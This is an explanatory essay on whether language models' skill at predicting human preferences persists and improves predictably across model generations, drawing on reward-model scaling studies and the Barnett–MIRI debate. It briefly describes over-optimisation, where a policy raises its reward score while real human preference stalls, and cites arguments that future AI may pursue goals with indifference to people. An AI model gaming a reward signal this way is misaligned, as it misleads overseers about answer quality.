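# Does Skill at Modelling Human Preferences Scale Predictably from One Model Generation to the Next?

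## What does it mean for preference modelling to scale predictably?

Preference modelling means training a computer program to predict what people will prefer. The program is usually a language model, a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict the next word. It is most often given two answers to the same question and has to predict which one a person will pick. Companies that build chatbots rely on these predictions during training, and some social scientists now use language models to estimate how people would answer a survey or behave in an experiment. Developers keep replacing their models, so it matters whether this skill carries over from one model to the next, and whether anyone can predict how much better the next model will be at it.

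### Learning from pairs of answers

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. A blunt answer tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer answer acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single practice run and choosing the one or two points that the audience should remember. If a person reads both and picks the warmer one, that choice, stored with the prompt and the two answers, is one item of preference data. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected such data by having paid workers chat with a model and choose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. They largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant.

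A preference model (or reward model, which is the same thing) turns each answer into a number. Developers typically take a language model and replace its last layer, the one that would predict the next word, with a layer that outputs a single score for the prompt and answer together. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, for ranking items from paired comparisons, then converts two scores into a probability:

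P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, a difference of 2 about 88%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. Elo ratings in chess work the same way on a different scale. One point of score equals about 174 Elo points in the conversion that Bai and colleagues use.

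Training adjusts the network so that the answers people chose get higher scores than the answers they rejected. It does this by reducing a penalty for each pair, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. When the model scores A ahead of B by 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The correction to the scores is proportional to one minus the probability of the person's choice, so a pair that the model already predicts correctly and with confidence barely changes them.

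*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that an answer in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison, so its strength can't be estimated from its own record, as a football team's can after many matches. Its score has to come from features of the text that it shares with other answers. How well a preference model scores answers therefore depends on the quality of the underlying language model, which is why scale may matter.

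The formula also rests on assumptions about people. In Sun and colleagues' interpretation, every answer has a fixed underlying value, each person adds a private bias to it, and the differences between those biases follow a particular bell-shaped distribution (the logistic). The 73% probability then describes a person drawn at random, and the same person would choose the same way every time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further conditions: a single number captures the preference, choices are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), and it doesn't matter who judges. Real choices often violate these conditions. The formula is still a useful approximation, but some of a preference model's errors may come from the formula rather than from a lack of skill in the network.

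Developers mainly use these scores for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train a language model to follow instructions, then fit a preference model to human comparisons, then adjust the language model (called the policy) so that its answers earn higher scores. If they optimise the policy too far, the score can keep rising while people's real preference for the answers stalls or falls. This is called over-optimisation.

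### Accuracy and log loss

Accuracy and log loss, two common measures of a preference model, can rank the same models differently. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer that the person chose. Log loss is the penalty described above, averaged over all pairs, and it measures the quality of the model's probabilities. Lower log loss is better, and a model that always gives each answer a 50% probability gets 0.69.

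Consider three invented models on the same ten comparisons. Each gives the same probability to its favoured answer in every pair.

| Invented model | Probability for its favoured answer | Correct out of 10 | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 60% | 8 | 80% | 0.59 |
| Calibrated | 80% | 8 | 80% | 0.50 |
| Overconfident | 99.9% | 9 | 90% | 0.69 |

Calibrated has a better log loss than Hesitant but the same accuracy. Overconfident is ten points more accurate than Calibrated, but its log loss is as bad as a coin flip's, because a single confident mistake adds more to the loss than nine correct answers remove. A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so it gets about 80% right of the pairs to which it gives 80%.

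Which measure matters depends on what the model is used for. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, since any transformation of the scores that preserves the ranking still picks the same best answer. Doubling every score, for instance, preserves the ranking but turns a 73% prediction into an 88% one. Bai and colleagues also want the probabilities to be accurate, because a gain in score then translates into an expected rate at which people will prefer the new answers. Forecasting how often people will choose something also requires accurate probabilities.

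Log loss is useful for studying trends because it registers small changes. Suppose the probability that a model gives to the right answer for a pair rises from 10% to 45% as the model grows. Log loss falls throughout, but accuracy doesn't change, because the pair is still scored as wrong until the probability crosses 50%.

### Ranking answers, predicting populations, predicting individuals

Choosing between two answers is a narrower task than much of what researchers now ask of language models, such as predicting how a population will respond. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, define survey simulation as estimating the probability of each response, given the question and a description of a group, such as its country, age and education. The model has to predict the whole distribution of responses. If 55% of a group agrees with a statement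 and 45% disagrees, a model that predicts everyone will agree is right about the majority but wrong about the other 45%.

Predicting one person's choice is a separate task. The model may receive that person's age or income, their replies to other questions, or a record of their earlier choices and earnings in an experiment, and must predict their next choice. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) grades predictions about individuals by accuracy or average error size, and predictions about distributions by the Wasserstein distance. This is the average distance one would have to shift the predicted answers along the scale to reproduce the real ones. The closeness of the two distributions is the model's simulation fidelity.

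*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows why a model's accuracy on individuals cannot stand in for its accuracy on the group's distribution of answers. Ten men aged 42 see the same material and answer on a scale from 0 to 2. Five answer 0, two answer 1 and three answer 2, so a perfect model of the group would give those answers probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%. Accuracy on individuals can be measured as one minus the average error as a share of the scale's width, which gives partial credit for near misses. By this measure, drawing answers from the true distribution scores 54%. Answering 1 every time scores 60%, although only two of the ten men gave that answer and the predictions show none of the group's disagreement.

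A claim that models are getting better at "predicting preferences" is incomplete unless it specifies the task. A model may improve at ranking chatbot answers without improving at reproducing the spread of opinion in a country, and neither improvement guarantees much about predicting a particular person's preferences. Each task also has its own limit. For ranking, the limit is the agreement ceiling, the highest accuracy any predictor can reach given how much people disagree with one another.

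### Scale and generation

People often confuse two meanings of "a bigger and better model". One is an increase in scale, which refers to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the amount of training data, or the compute (the total arithmetic used in training). In a scaling experiment, researchers vary one or more of these and keep the rest of the setup fixed. Ziems and colleagues, for example, compare a series of models that share an architecture and training text but differ in training compute. If predictions improve along such a series, compute is the natural explanation.

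A generation is a released model and its successor, and here almost everything may change at once. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released V4 in April 2026 as the successor to V3.2. The older model has 671 billion parameters. V4 came in two versions, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters according to *Indexing the Unreadable* (2026), so that one of the two successors is less than half the size of its predecessor. The developer's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), nevertheless puts the base version of this smaller model ahead of the old one on most of its general tests, and credits changes in architecture, data and training. (A base model is one that has had only the initial learning from text. Post-training, which includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, comes afterwards.)

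A scaling result describes what happens when one quantity grows and the training recipe stays fixed, but developers usually change the recipe between generations. The result therefore does not settle how the next generation will perform. The new data may contain more or fewer of the conversations from which a model learns what people like, and post-training may improve one kind of prediction while weakening another. Likewise, if a successor predicts choices better than its predecessor did, that alone does not show that size was the reason, or that more size would help again.

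### Persistence, improvement and predictability

Three claims about successive model generations need separate evidence. Persistence means that later models can still do what earlier models could. Improvement means that each generation does the task better than the last. Predictability means that researchers can forecast the size of the improvement before testing the later model.

The invented scores below show how they differ. Each score is one generation's accuracy on the same fixed set of comparisons, with four generations in all. In this example, a model has the skill if it scores at least 70%, and the forecast is a straight line through the first two generations' scores.

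| Invented series | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Persists? | Improves? | Predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 72% | 75% | 78% | 81% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jumpy | 72% | 73% | 81% | 82% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Declining | 80% | 78% | 76% | 74% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Broken | 74% | 78% | 66% | 83% | No | No | No |

Scores can improve with every generation without being predictable. Jumpy's scores rise across all four generations, but a forecaster who had seen the first two would have expected 74% from the third, which reached 81%. Declining's scores get worse, yet they are perfectly forecastable. If the decline continued, the model would fall below the 70% mark in the seventh generation.

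Even persistence is less simple than it looks in the table, because an average can hide losses. Suppose the set holds 100 comparisons and accuracy rises from 72% to 75%. The newer model may have corrected 13 of its predecessor's errors but got 10 pairs wrong that its predecessor got right. The skill has then persisted on average, but not for someone who depended on those 10 pairs, perhaps because they all concern medical advice.

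### Power laws and log-linear trends

The hope of predictability rests largely on scaling laws. A scaling law is a fitted formula that links a model's loss or accuracy to its scale, and the best-known form is the power law. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, take as their starting point a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which described the loss in next-word prediction in this way. Under a power law, multiplying the scale by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. If ten times the compute cuts the loss by a tenth, a loss of 0.60 becomes 0.54, then 0.49 after another tenfold increase, then 0.44. The percentage saved is the same at each step, but each step costs ten times as much as the one before. Plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall on a straight line, which Ziems and colleagues write as

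log(loss) ≈ β · log(compute) + α

The intercept α sets the level of the line. The slope β is negative when compute helps, and a steeper slope means faster progress.

A log-linear trend usually means one that takes the logarithm of scale only. Each tenfold increase in scale adds the same number of points, so accuracy might go from 62% to 66% to 70%. Bai and colleagues use the term this way for accuracy plotted against the logarithm of model size, but Ziems and colleagues use it for the line above, where both sides are logarithms.

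Neither pattern can continue indefinitely in preference modelling, because people disagree about which answer is better. Accuracy must level off below 100% and loss above zero. If eight people in ten prefer answer A, the best possible prediction for that pair is 80%, and its average log loss is 0.50 however large the model. A straight-line trend that fits small models well will have to flatten as it nears such a limit.

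Forecasting accuracy usually takes one more step than forecasting loss. Ziems and colleagues first fit the line from compute to loss, then a second curve from loss to accuracy. Extending the forecast to a much larger model assumes that the line continues beyond the models used to fit it, and that a given loss will still correspond to the same accuracy. Both assumptions are less likely to hold for a new generation than for a larger model with the same recipe, because a new recipe can change the line's intercept, its slope or the second curve even without more compute.

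## Why might later models be expected to keep the skill?

A trend in past scores is a better guide to future ones if there is some reason for it to continue. The usual reason starts from the way developers train language models, and it fits in four lines:

1. Text is full of evidence about what people want.
2. To predict text better, a model has to use that evidence.
3. Later models predict text better than earlier ones.
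4. Later models will therefore model preferences better.

The three premises are all roughly true, but the conclusion claims more than they support.

### The evidence in text

Reviews, complaints, advice columns and love letters all record what somebody wanted and whether they got it, but their writers leave out much that they expect readers to know. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026) argues that nobody can list every exception to a request, so people fill the gaps from the situation, earlier conversations and a shared culture. Even a friend who fetches you a coffee may bring a hot one when you wanted it iced. A model has to learn what is left unstated from indirect evidence in other people's writing.

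Models seem able to learn much of this skill. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 everyday behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They had 555 Americans rate how appropriate the behaviour was, from 0 to 9, with about 40 ratings per scenario. They asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to estimate the average rating for each scenario. Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, which was closer than any of the 555 people came with their own ratings.

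The comparison favours the model because the researchers asked it to estimate the average rating but asked people for their own opinions. Someone who saw nothing wrong with crying on a bus, but knew that most people disagreed, would still have given a high rating and scored worse than the model. GPT-4.5 had also been through post-training, so next-word prediction may not explain all of its accuracy. Still, an average error of 0.68 on this scale is small, and it is hard to see how a model could achieve it if its training text held little evidence about what people approve of.

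### What better prediction teaches

If a hotel review begins by saying that the room was directly above a nightclub, a model needs something equivalent to the knowledge that guests want to sleep to predict the next sentence well. Millions of such cases push a model towards learning what people want, but only as far as this improves its predictions. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, a post on how an AI might infer human values, argues that training for predictive power alone is not enough to locate those values. They appear only at a narrow level of description, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics, and a model could predict well without representing people at that level. This may not matter to someone who only needs forecasts about familiar cases. A model that has only learned which complaints follow which hotel descriptions will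 do fine on hotels, but may fail on a choice that nobody has written about.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that the training text limits what prediction can teach. A model trained on web text approximates the distribution of that text, and a larger model does so more closely. He imagines prompting a model with the start of a sentence that gives the solution to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Even if the model had worked out the solution, a good predictor would not write it, because such a sentence on today's internet is unlikely to continue with the real solution. He thinks instruction tuning doesn't remove this limit, because the model then predicts what the question-answerer in its new training examples would write. He expects answers to become truer as prediction improves at first, but not later, when the remaining gains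 come from copying people's errors more exactly.

Millidge argued against the idea that predicting web text leads to superintelligence, mainly because web text contains no superintelligent behaviour. That objection is much weaker for modelling human preferences, which web text contains in enormous quantities. GPT-4.5's result also suggests that a model can beat individual people at estimating a group's view without examples of anyone doing so, presumably because errors that differ from writer to writer partly cancel out.

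His point about copied errors does apply here. People write many false things about what other people want, including stereotypes, flattery and politicians' claims to speak for voters. A model asked how farmers would answer a survey question may reproduce what journalists write about farmers, and a better text predictor could reproduce it more faithfully.

Millidge also notes that many different accounts of human psychology fit the same text, so even a perfect reasoner might be unable to choose between them. Scientists can run experiments to rule some out, but a model learning from a fixed body of text can't. *Heroin model*, a post about an AI that infers what people want from what they do, goes further, arguing that all human actions are compatible with perfect rationality if people are assumed to have complicated enough desires. This is a serious problem for an AI meant to give people what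 they really want, but a smaller one for forecasting, because two accounts that predict the same choices are equally good forecasts until a new situation arises in which their predictions differ.

### Better on average, worse at one task

The premise that later models predict text better is less safe for released generations than for larger models trained with the same recipe, partly because post-training can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Millidge observes that hopes for progress have shifted from scaling the initial training to scaling reinforcement learning. If most of a later model's gains come from reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, the four-line argument gives little reason to expect that model to be better at guessing what people like.

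A later model could predict text better on average but do worse on words that depend on somebody's preferences, because those words may be a small share of the test text. If they make up 1% of it and the loss on them rises from 3.0 to 3.3, that adds only 0.003 to the average loss. A fall in the average from 2.00 to 1.90 over the same period would hide the decline. This is perhaps unlikely when only the model's size changes, since larger models tend to improve at most things together. It is easier to imagine when the developer has also changed the training data.

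In tests by Strimling and colleagues, whether the newer model did better depended on the measure. In August 2025 they gave the same 555 scenarios to GPT-5, which OpenAI had just released. Its estimates explained 91% of the variation in the average ratings, against 89% for GPT-4.5, but its average error was larger, at 0.81 points against 0.68. The share of variation explained depends on whether a model gets the scenarios in the right relative positions. Adding one point to every estimate would not change that share, but could increase the average error by up to a point. GPT-5 was therefore slightly better at judging which behaviours people find more appropriate, but worse at predicting the actual ratings.

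The individual scenarios show gains and losses too. People gave waving to a friend in one's own room an average rating of 7.72. GPT-4.5 predicted 3.02, an error of 4.70, while GPT-5's error was 1.13. Of the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5 did worst, GPT-5 came closer on seven and did slightly worse on three, including kissing at the movies, which both models overrated by almost three points. GPT-5's average error over all 555 scenarios was larger, so it must have done worse on average on the other 545. The two models' errors were also correlated (0.48), so some of GPT-4.5's weaknesses persisted in GPT-5.

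This comparison covers one prompt and one pair of models, and the researchers couldn't match the settings exactly because they could not control how random GPT-5's answers were. They also had no access to training details that might explain the difference between the models. Still, GPT-5 was closer to the average than 99% of the people, so the skill persisted, though whether it improved depends on whether the user needs a ranking or a number.

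The four-line argument is a fair reason to expect progress over many preference tasks taken together. It is much weaker for a single task and a single pair of generations, and it gives no estimate of how large the progress will be.

### Keeping or copying the old model

A developer can keep running its old model just to predict preferences and use the new model for everything else. The task then stays feasible even if the new model is worse at it.

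Alternatively, the developer can copy the skill by running the old model on a large set of comparisons, recording which answer it prefers in each, and training the new model to make the same choices. If the old model agrees with people on 75 pairs out of 100, and the new one learns to match the old one on 95 of them, the new model will agree with people on at least 70. It could reach 80 if all five differences were corrections, but training on the old model's choices doesn't teach it to make corrections. Either way, the new model keeps most of the old model's errors.

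This argument is stronger than the one from text prediction because it requires no assumption about what training teaches, though it does require the task to stay the same. Preference models score answers that other models write, and a new policy may write longer, cleverer or stranger answers than any in the old preference model's training data. The old model's 75% accuracy was measured on the old answers. People's tastes also change, as do the products, politicians and slang they have opinions about.

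The argument also works better for developers than for their customers. Strimling and colleagues queried GPT-4.5 through OpenAI's servers in May 2025, and OpenAI retired it that summer. By August they could compare GPT-5 with the estimates they had saved, but they could no longer test GPT-4.5 on scenarios beyond the original 555. Anyone who uses a model through a developer's servers can lose access in this way, while someone who has downloaded the model's weights can keep using it as long as they have a computer to run it on.

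For a developer with a fixed task, later models are therefore almost certain to keep the skill. This argument doesn't imply that the next model will be better, let alone by how much.

### Barnett's claim about GPT-4 and its successors

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an average person, and predicted that this would become more obvious as models grew more capable and learned to handle more than text. He relied on informal evidence that GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant, even when their literal words allowed another interpretation. He offered to bet against anyone who expected models in the near future to be worse than people at such judgements.

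Barnett was addressing Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had long warned about advanced AI. In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), a person whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and a wish-granting device can fulfil the wish literally by throwing her out. Barnett took stories like this to mean that MIRI expected it to be very difficult to write down what people value in a form a machine could use. GPT-4 seemed to him to come close to providing that form, since anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and read the answer. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

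Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting an AI to want those things, and he later added a note to the same effect at the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. His reply is about motivation, and he concedes Barnett's point about forecasting, at least for the very long run. This has little bearing on the next model, because an AI far beyond human ability could be excellent at predicting approval even if some earlier generations got worse at it.

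Bensinger's main reply was also about motivation, but part of it supports the case for improvement. He argued that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, whereas nothing similar corrects its goals. A reasoning flaw that stops a system from learning human psychology will probably also impair its grasp of economics and biochemistry, so pressure to be right about many subjects tends to repair the flaw. If that is correct, skill at predicting people should rise with general ability. However, the argument applies to large defects, and a model can lose several points of accuracy on one kind of comparison without having a reasoning flaw that would also affect its biochemistry.

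Soares came closest to disputing the models' competence. He doubted that GPT-4 could identify, in a usable form, the goals that would still be good if a far more powerful system pursued them to the limit. When Barnett pressed him for a prediction, he proposed training a model only on material from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the multimodal models then on the way to give an indirect answer, such as having the machines work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Soares considered this test only loosely related to the ability in question. It tests whether a model can invent a new idea in moral philosophy, which is very different from predicting which of two answers a person will pick.

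Some of the disagreement came from the phrase "human values". One reader observed that Barnett and most commenters meant the values people report when asked, while MIRI meant what people would endorse after much more reflection. A comment on *A case for AI alignment being difficult* took Barnett's side and similarly limited its claim to values "as they are expressed linguistically". The difference is decisive for forecasting because researchers can check a model's predictions of reported values by asking people, but have nothing to check its predictions of idealised values against. They therefore can't say whether one generation of models predicts idealised values better than the last.

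Barnett reviewed his post a year later and stood by it, though he regretted its careless wording. He restated his claim mainly in terms of behaviour, saying that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended, without the disastrous literalness of the old thought experiments. Someone could accept that claim and still doubt that models will keep getting better at predicting people's choices.

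When the dispute returned in 2025, it was mostly about motivation. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that learning from human writing makes an AI more inclined to care about the things people care about, but not by enough to help, because learning facts about a word like "kindness" in order to predict text does not make a system aim at kindness. Joe Carlsmith, responding to the book in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, was less sure that AIs would turn out so alien, given how much human writing goes into their early training. Both sides accept that human text teaches models about human concepts, which is the premise needed to forecast that later models will keep the skill.

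Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) is also about motivation, and predicts that future AI will pursue its goals with complete indifference to people unless researchers make a conceptual breakthrough. Byrnes expects that AI to be different in kind from today's language models. If he is right, the argument from text prediction will stop applying once the new kind takes over, because a system that doesn't learn mainly by predicting human writing won't necessarily get better at predicting human preferences as it learns. A developer could still keep an old language model to predict those preferences.

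## How does accuracy grow when only size and data change?

The cleanest evidence about scale comes from experiments that measure preference models' accuracy on comparisons held back from training. Three of the best-known date from 2020 to 2022, and their models are now outdated. The largest had 52 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as the larger DeepSeek V4 model. These experiments still matter because they tested accuracy against real human choices, which much of the later work does not, and because two of them quantified the gain from each increase in scale.

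### Summaries of Reddit posts

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to read a Reddit post and two short summaries of it, then choose the better summary. Their dataset has 64,832 of these comparisons. They built seven preference models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, from language models already trained to write summaries, and trained them on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons.

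Each doubling of model size added about 1.8 percentage points of accuracy, and each doubling of the data about 1.1. The sizes span a little over six doublings, so the total gain from size was about 11 points, compared with about 3 from the three doublings of data. At these rates, it would take about three times as many comparisons to match the gain from one doubling of size.

The 6.7-billion-parameter model was already approaching the accuracy of a single person, but it may not have been close to the agreement ceiling. If eight people in ten prefer summary A, two people drawn at random will agree 68% of the time, while a model that always picks A will be right 80% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, so a model that predicted the majority's choice well could have scored higher than any of them.

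The slope for size was roughly the same on a different kind of text. On summaries of news articles, which the preference models had not trained on, the 1.3-billion-parameter model agreed with people 62.4% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter model 66.5%, a gain of about 1.7 points per doubling of size. This estimate rests on only two models, and average accuracy can rise while a bias remains. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators.

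Stiennon and colleagues also checked whether people prefer the summary that a language model gives the higher probability, without training the model on any human choices. Making the model larger did not reliably improve the agreement, which complicates the argument from text prediction. A larger model may well contain more knowledge of what readers like, but its probabilities for the text were a poor way to extract that knowledge.

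### Training on pairs or on good answers only

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested how much the method of training on human choices matters in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They used seven Anthropic models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before, which had all learned from the same amount of text. They trained the models in two ways, imitation learning and preference modelling. In imitation learning, the model learns to write the better answer in each pair and never sees the worse one. It is then counted as choosing whichever new answer it gives the higher average probability per token (a word or piece of a word). In preference modelling, the model learns from both answers.

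Preference modelling did far better than the other method on ranked data, in which answers lie on a continuum from worse to better. The three ranked tasks were judging the OpenAI summaries, choosing the most sensible continuation of a described event, and choosing the more pleasant of two situations. On these tasks, the advantage of preference modelling also tended to grow with model size. On binary data, where an answer is either right or wrong, the two methods did about equally well across sizes. Binary tasks included telling whether a Python function passes its tests and whether an action is morally acceptable.

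Most comparisons of chatbot answers are ranked data, so this gives some reason to hope that scale will help with them. The explanation is less certain. Askell and colleagues note that their models had already been trained on a lot of Python, which gave imitation an advantage on the programming task. The results might therefore depend on how much relevant text a model has already been trained on, rather than on whether the data is ranked or binary. With only three ranked datasets and six binary ones, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

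### A formula for helpfulness

Bai and colleagues then used models of the same seven sizes to predict the choices of paid workers who chatted with Anthropic's assistants. The data included about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. For the harmlessness data, workers tried to provoke the assistant and marked the more harmful of its two replies. The models trained on each comparison only once, so their accuracy partway through training also shows roughly how accurate they would have been with a smaller dataset.

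For the helpfulness data, they fitted this formula:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 · log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. With 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons, both logarithms are zero and accuracy is 72%. A smaller model or dataset makes its logarithm negative, which lowers accuracy.

They do not state the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, ten times as many parameters add 0.007 × 2.30 = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. In base 10, the gain is only 0.7 points. The natural logarithm is more likely, because that is what "log" means in most machine-learning code. The rate for Reddit summaries implies a much larger gain of about 6 points, because a tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings at 1.8 points each.

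| Data and reading of the formula | Model sizes | Points per doubling of size | Points per doubling of data | Points for ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 160M–13B | 1.8 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| Helpfulness, natural logarithm | 13M–52B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Helpfulness, base-10 logarithm | 13M–52B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

With the natural logarithm, the two studies' estimates are almost the same for the value of more data but differ nearly fourfold for the value of a larger model. Whatever the base, doubling the model helped more than doubling the data for Reddit summaries, but only about half as much as doubling the data for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues wanted to know whether to spend money on larger models or on more comparisons, and someone who relied on the earlier slopes would have chosen wrongly for their data.

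According to the formula, raising accuracy on helpfulness from 72% to 80% would take about 92,000 times as many parameters if only size changed, or about 200 times as many comparisons if only data changed. These extrapolations go too far beyond the models used to fit the formula to be trusted, but they suggest that increasing size was an inefficient way to improve accuracy on this task.

A slope this shallow is also hard to measure. If the researchers held back 5% of the helpfulness data, as in their standard split, the test contained about 4,800 comparisons. An accuracy of 72% on a test that size has a standard error of about 0.65 points, more than the half-point gain from doubling the model. Testing both models on the same comparisons removes some of this error. Still, the slope only becomes clear across a wide range of sizes, and a model and its successor may be too close in size to reveal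 it.

### Why the two slopes differ

Noisy labels are an obvious suspect. Anthropic's workers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time, whereas OpenAI's labellers agreed with theirs 77% of the time. Suppose that a share e of the test labels are wrong at random. A model whose true accuracy is a will then score

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

so every real gain shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. With 20% of labels wrong, a real gain of ten points shows up as six.

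But random errors in the test labels can't account for the whole difference. No model can reliably score above 1 − e, and the fit for helpfulness reaches about 72%, so at most 28% of the labels were wrong and the factor was at least 0.44. Even if every label on the Reddit summaries was correct, label errors would make the helpfulness slope at most 2.3 times shallower, but it is 3.7 times shallower if the logarithm is natural. The rest must come from something else, such as the task, the models or the range of sizes.

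Accuracy on summaries may also grow less steadily than a single slope implies. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained their own models on the OpenAI summaries and found a fairly sharp change in behaviour between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. They said this made simple predictions difficult, and tentatively suggested that it arose because a model of about 6 billion parameters had generated the data. OpenAI's seven preference models spanned the same region, so 1.8 points per doubling could be an average over stretches with quite different slopes. The sharp change may also have come from Anthropic's recipe, which included an extra stage of training. In either case, a forecaster who had fitted a line to Anthropic's small models on this data could have been badly wrong about the large ones.

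Bai and colleagues found that a model trained mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other, but that larger models handled a mixture of the two better. Weighting harmlessness ten times as heavily as usual in training raised the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model, but by only 1.5% for the largest. A developer who combines several kinds of preference data may therefore gain more from size than the formula for helpfulness alone implies.

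### More comparisons, or better ones

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) used four public datasets, including one from Anthropic, to measure the effect of adding data. It tested language models of 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The models came from different developers and were trained on different text, so the study is better evidence about data than about size.

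The gain from a doubling depended heavily on the dataset. It was largest for SafeRLHF, a set of about 30,000 safety comparisons, where each doubling added 2.4 to 4.7 points, depending on the model. That is two to four times the rate for Reddit summaries. On Anthropic's data, a tenth to a quarter of the comparisons was enough to reach 95% of the final accuracy.

The Anthropic result fits the helpfulness formula rather well. With the natural logarithm, the formula gives a 3.5-point drop in accuracy when the data is cut to a tenth, and a model that falls from 72% to 68.5% keeps 95% of its accuracy. The loss is larger than that percentage suggests, because a coin flip gets 50% and 3.5 points is about a sixth of the model's original advantage over chance.

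They also found that, on all four datasets, larger models gained less from doubling the data than smaller ones did. This conflicts with the helpfulness formula, which adds a term for size to a term for data and so implies that doubling the data helps models of every size equally. If Shen and colleagues are right, a developer who moves to a larger model should expect each additional batch of comparisons to help less than it did with the smaller one.

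Adding data was even less reliable when the test data came from a different source than the training data. Shen and colleagues used RewardBench, a public benchmark that tests preference models on chat, reasoning and safety, and found that more training data often didn't help and sometimes lowered scores. In one comparison, training on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset. Most estimates of how accuracy grows with data come from tests on held-back comparisons from the same collection as the training data. These estimates measure how quickly a model learns the tastes and habits of one group of labellers, and they can overstate how much it will improve at judging anything else.

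A model's predictions can also deteriorate in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. When Shen and colleagues randomly reversed 30% of the training labels, their models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy, but the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%.

### A power law without human choices

The smoothest scaling curve in recent work comes from POLAR, a method that Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, developed at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University. Human comparisons are expensive, so POLAR begins with a task that needs none. The researchers collect answers to the same prompt from many language models, then take two answers from one model (A₁ and A₂) and one from another (B). The network receives A₁ as a reference and has to give A₂ a higher score than B. Its loss for each case is

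−log σ( r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B) )

which has the same form as the usual penalty for preference models. The network trains on human rankings only afterwards.

The researchers trained five networks of 50 million to 1 billion parameters and measured the loss on new examples of the first task. The loss closely followed a power law, L = 0.9 · N^−0.0425, where N is the number of parameters. Increasing the parameters tenfold reduces the loss by about 9%. The loss follows a similar law for training compute, falling by about 8% when compute increases tenfold. The fits have R² values of 0.989 and 0.991, so the fitted lines account for about 99% of the variation between the points.

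An R² of 0.99 is weaker evidence of a straight line than it sounds when a steadily falling curve has only a few points. For example, an invented quantity might fall from 100 to 90, 81.5, 74.5 and 69 over five equally spaced model sizes. A straight line fits these points with an R² of 0.987, although the drop at each step shrinks from 10 to 5.5. Extending the line gives a next value of about 60, while extending the slowdown gives 65. The POLAR curve may be straight, but its R² can't establish that. A better test would be to predict the loss of a much larger network before training it.

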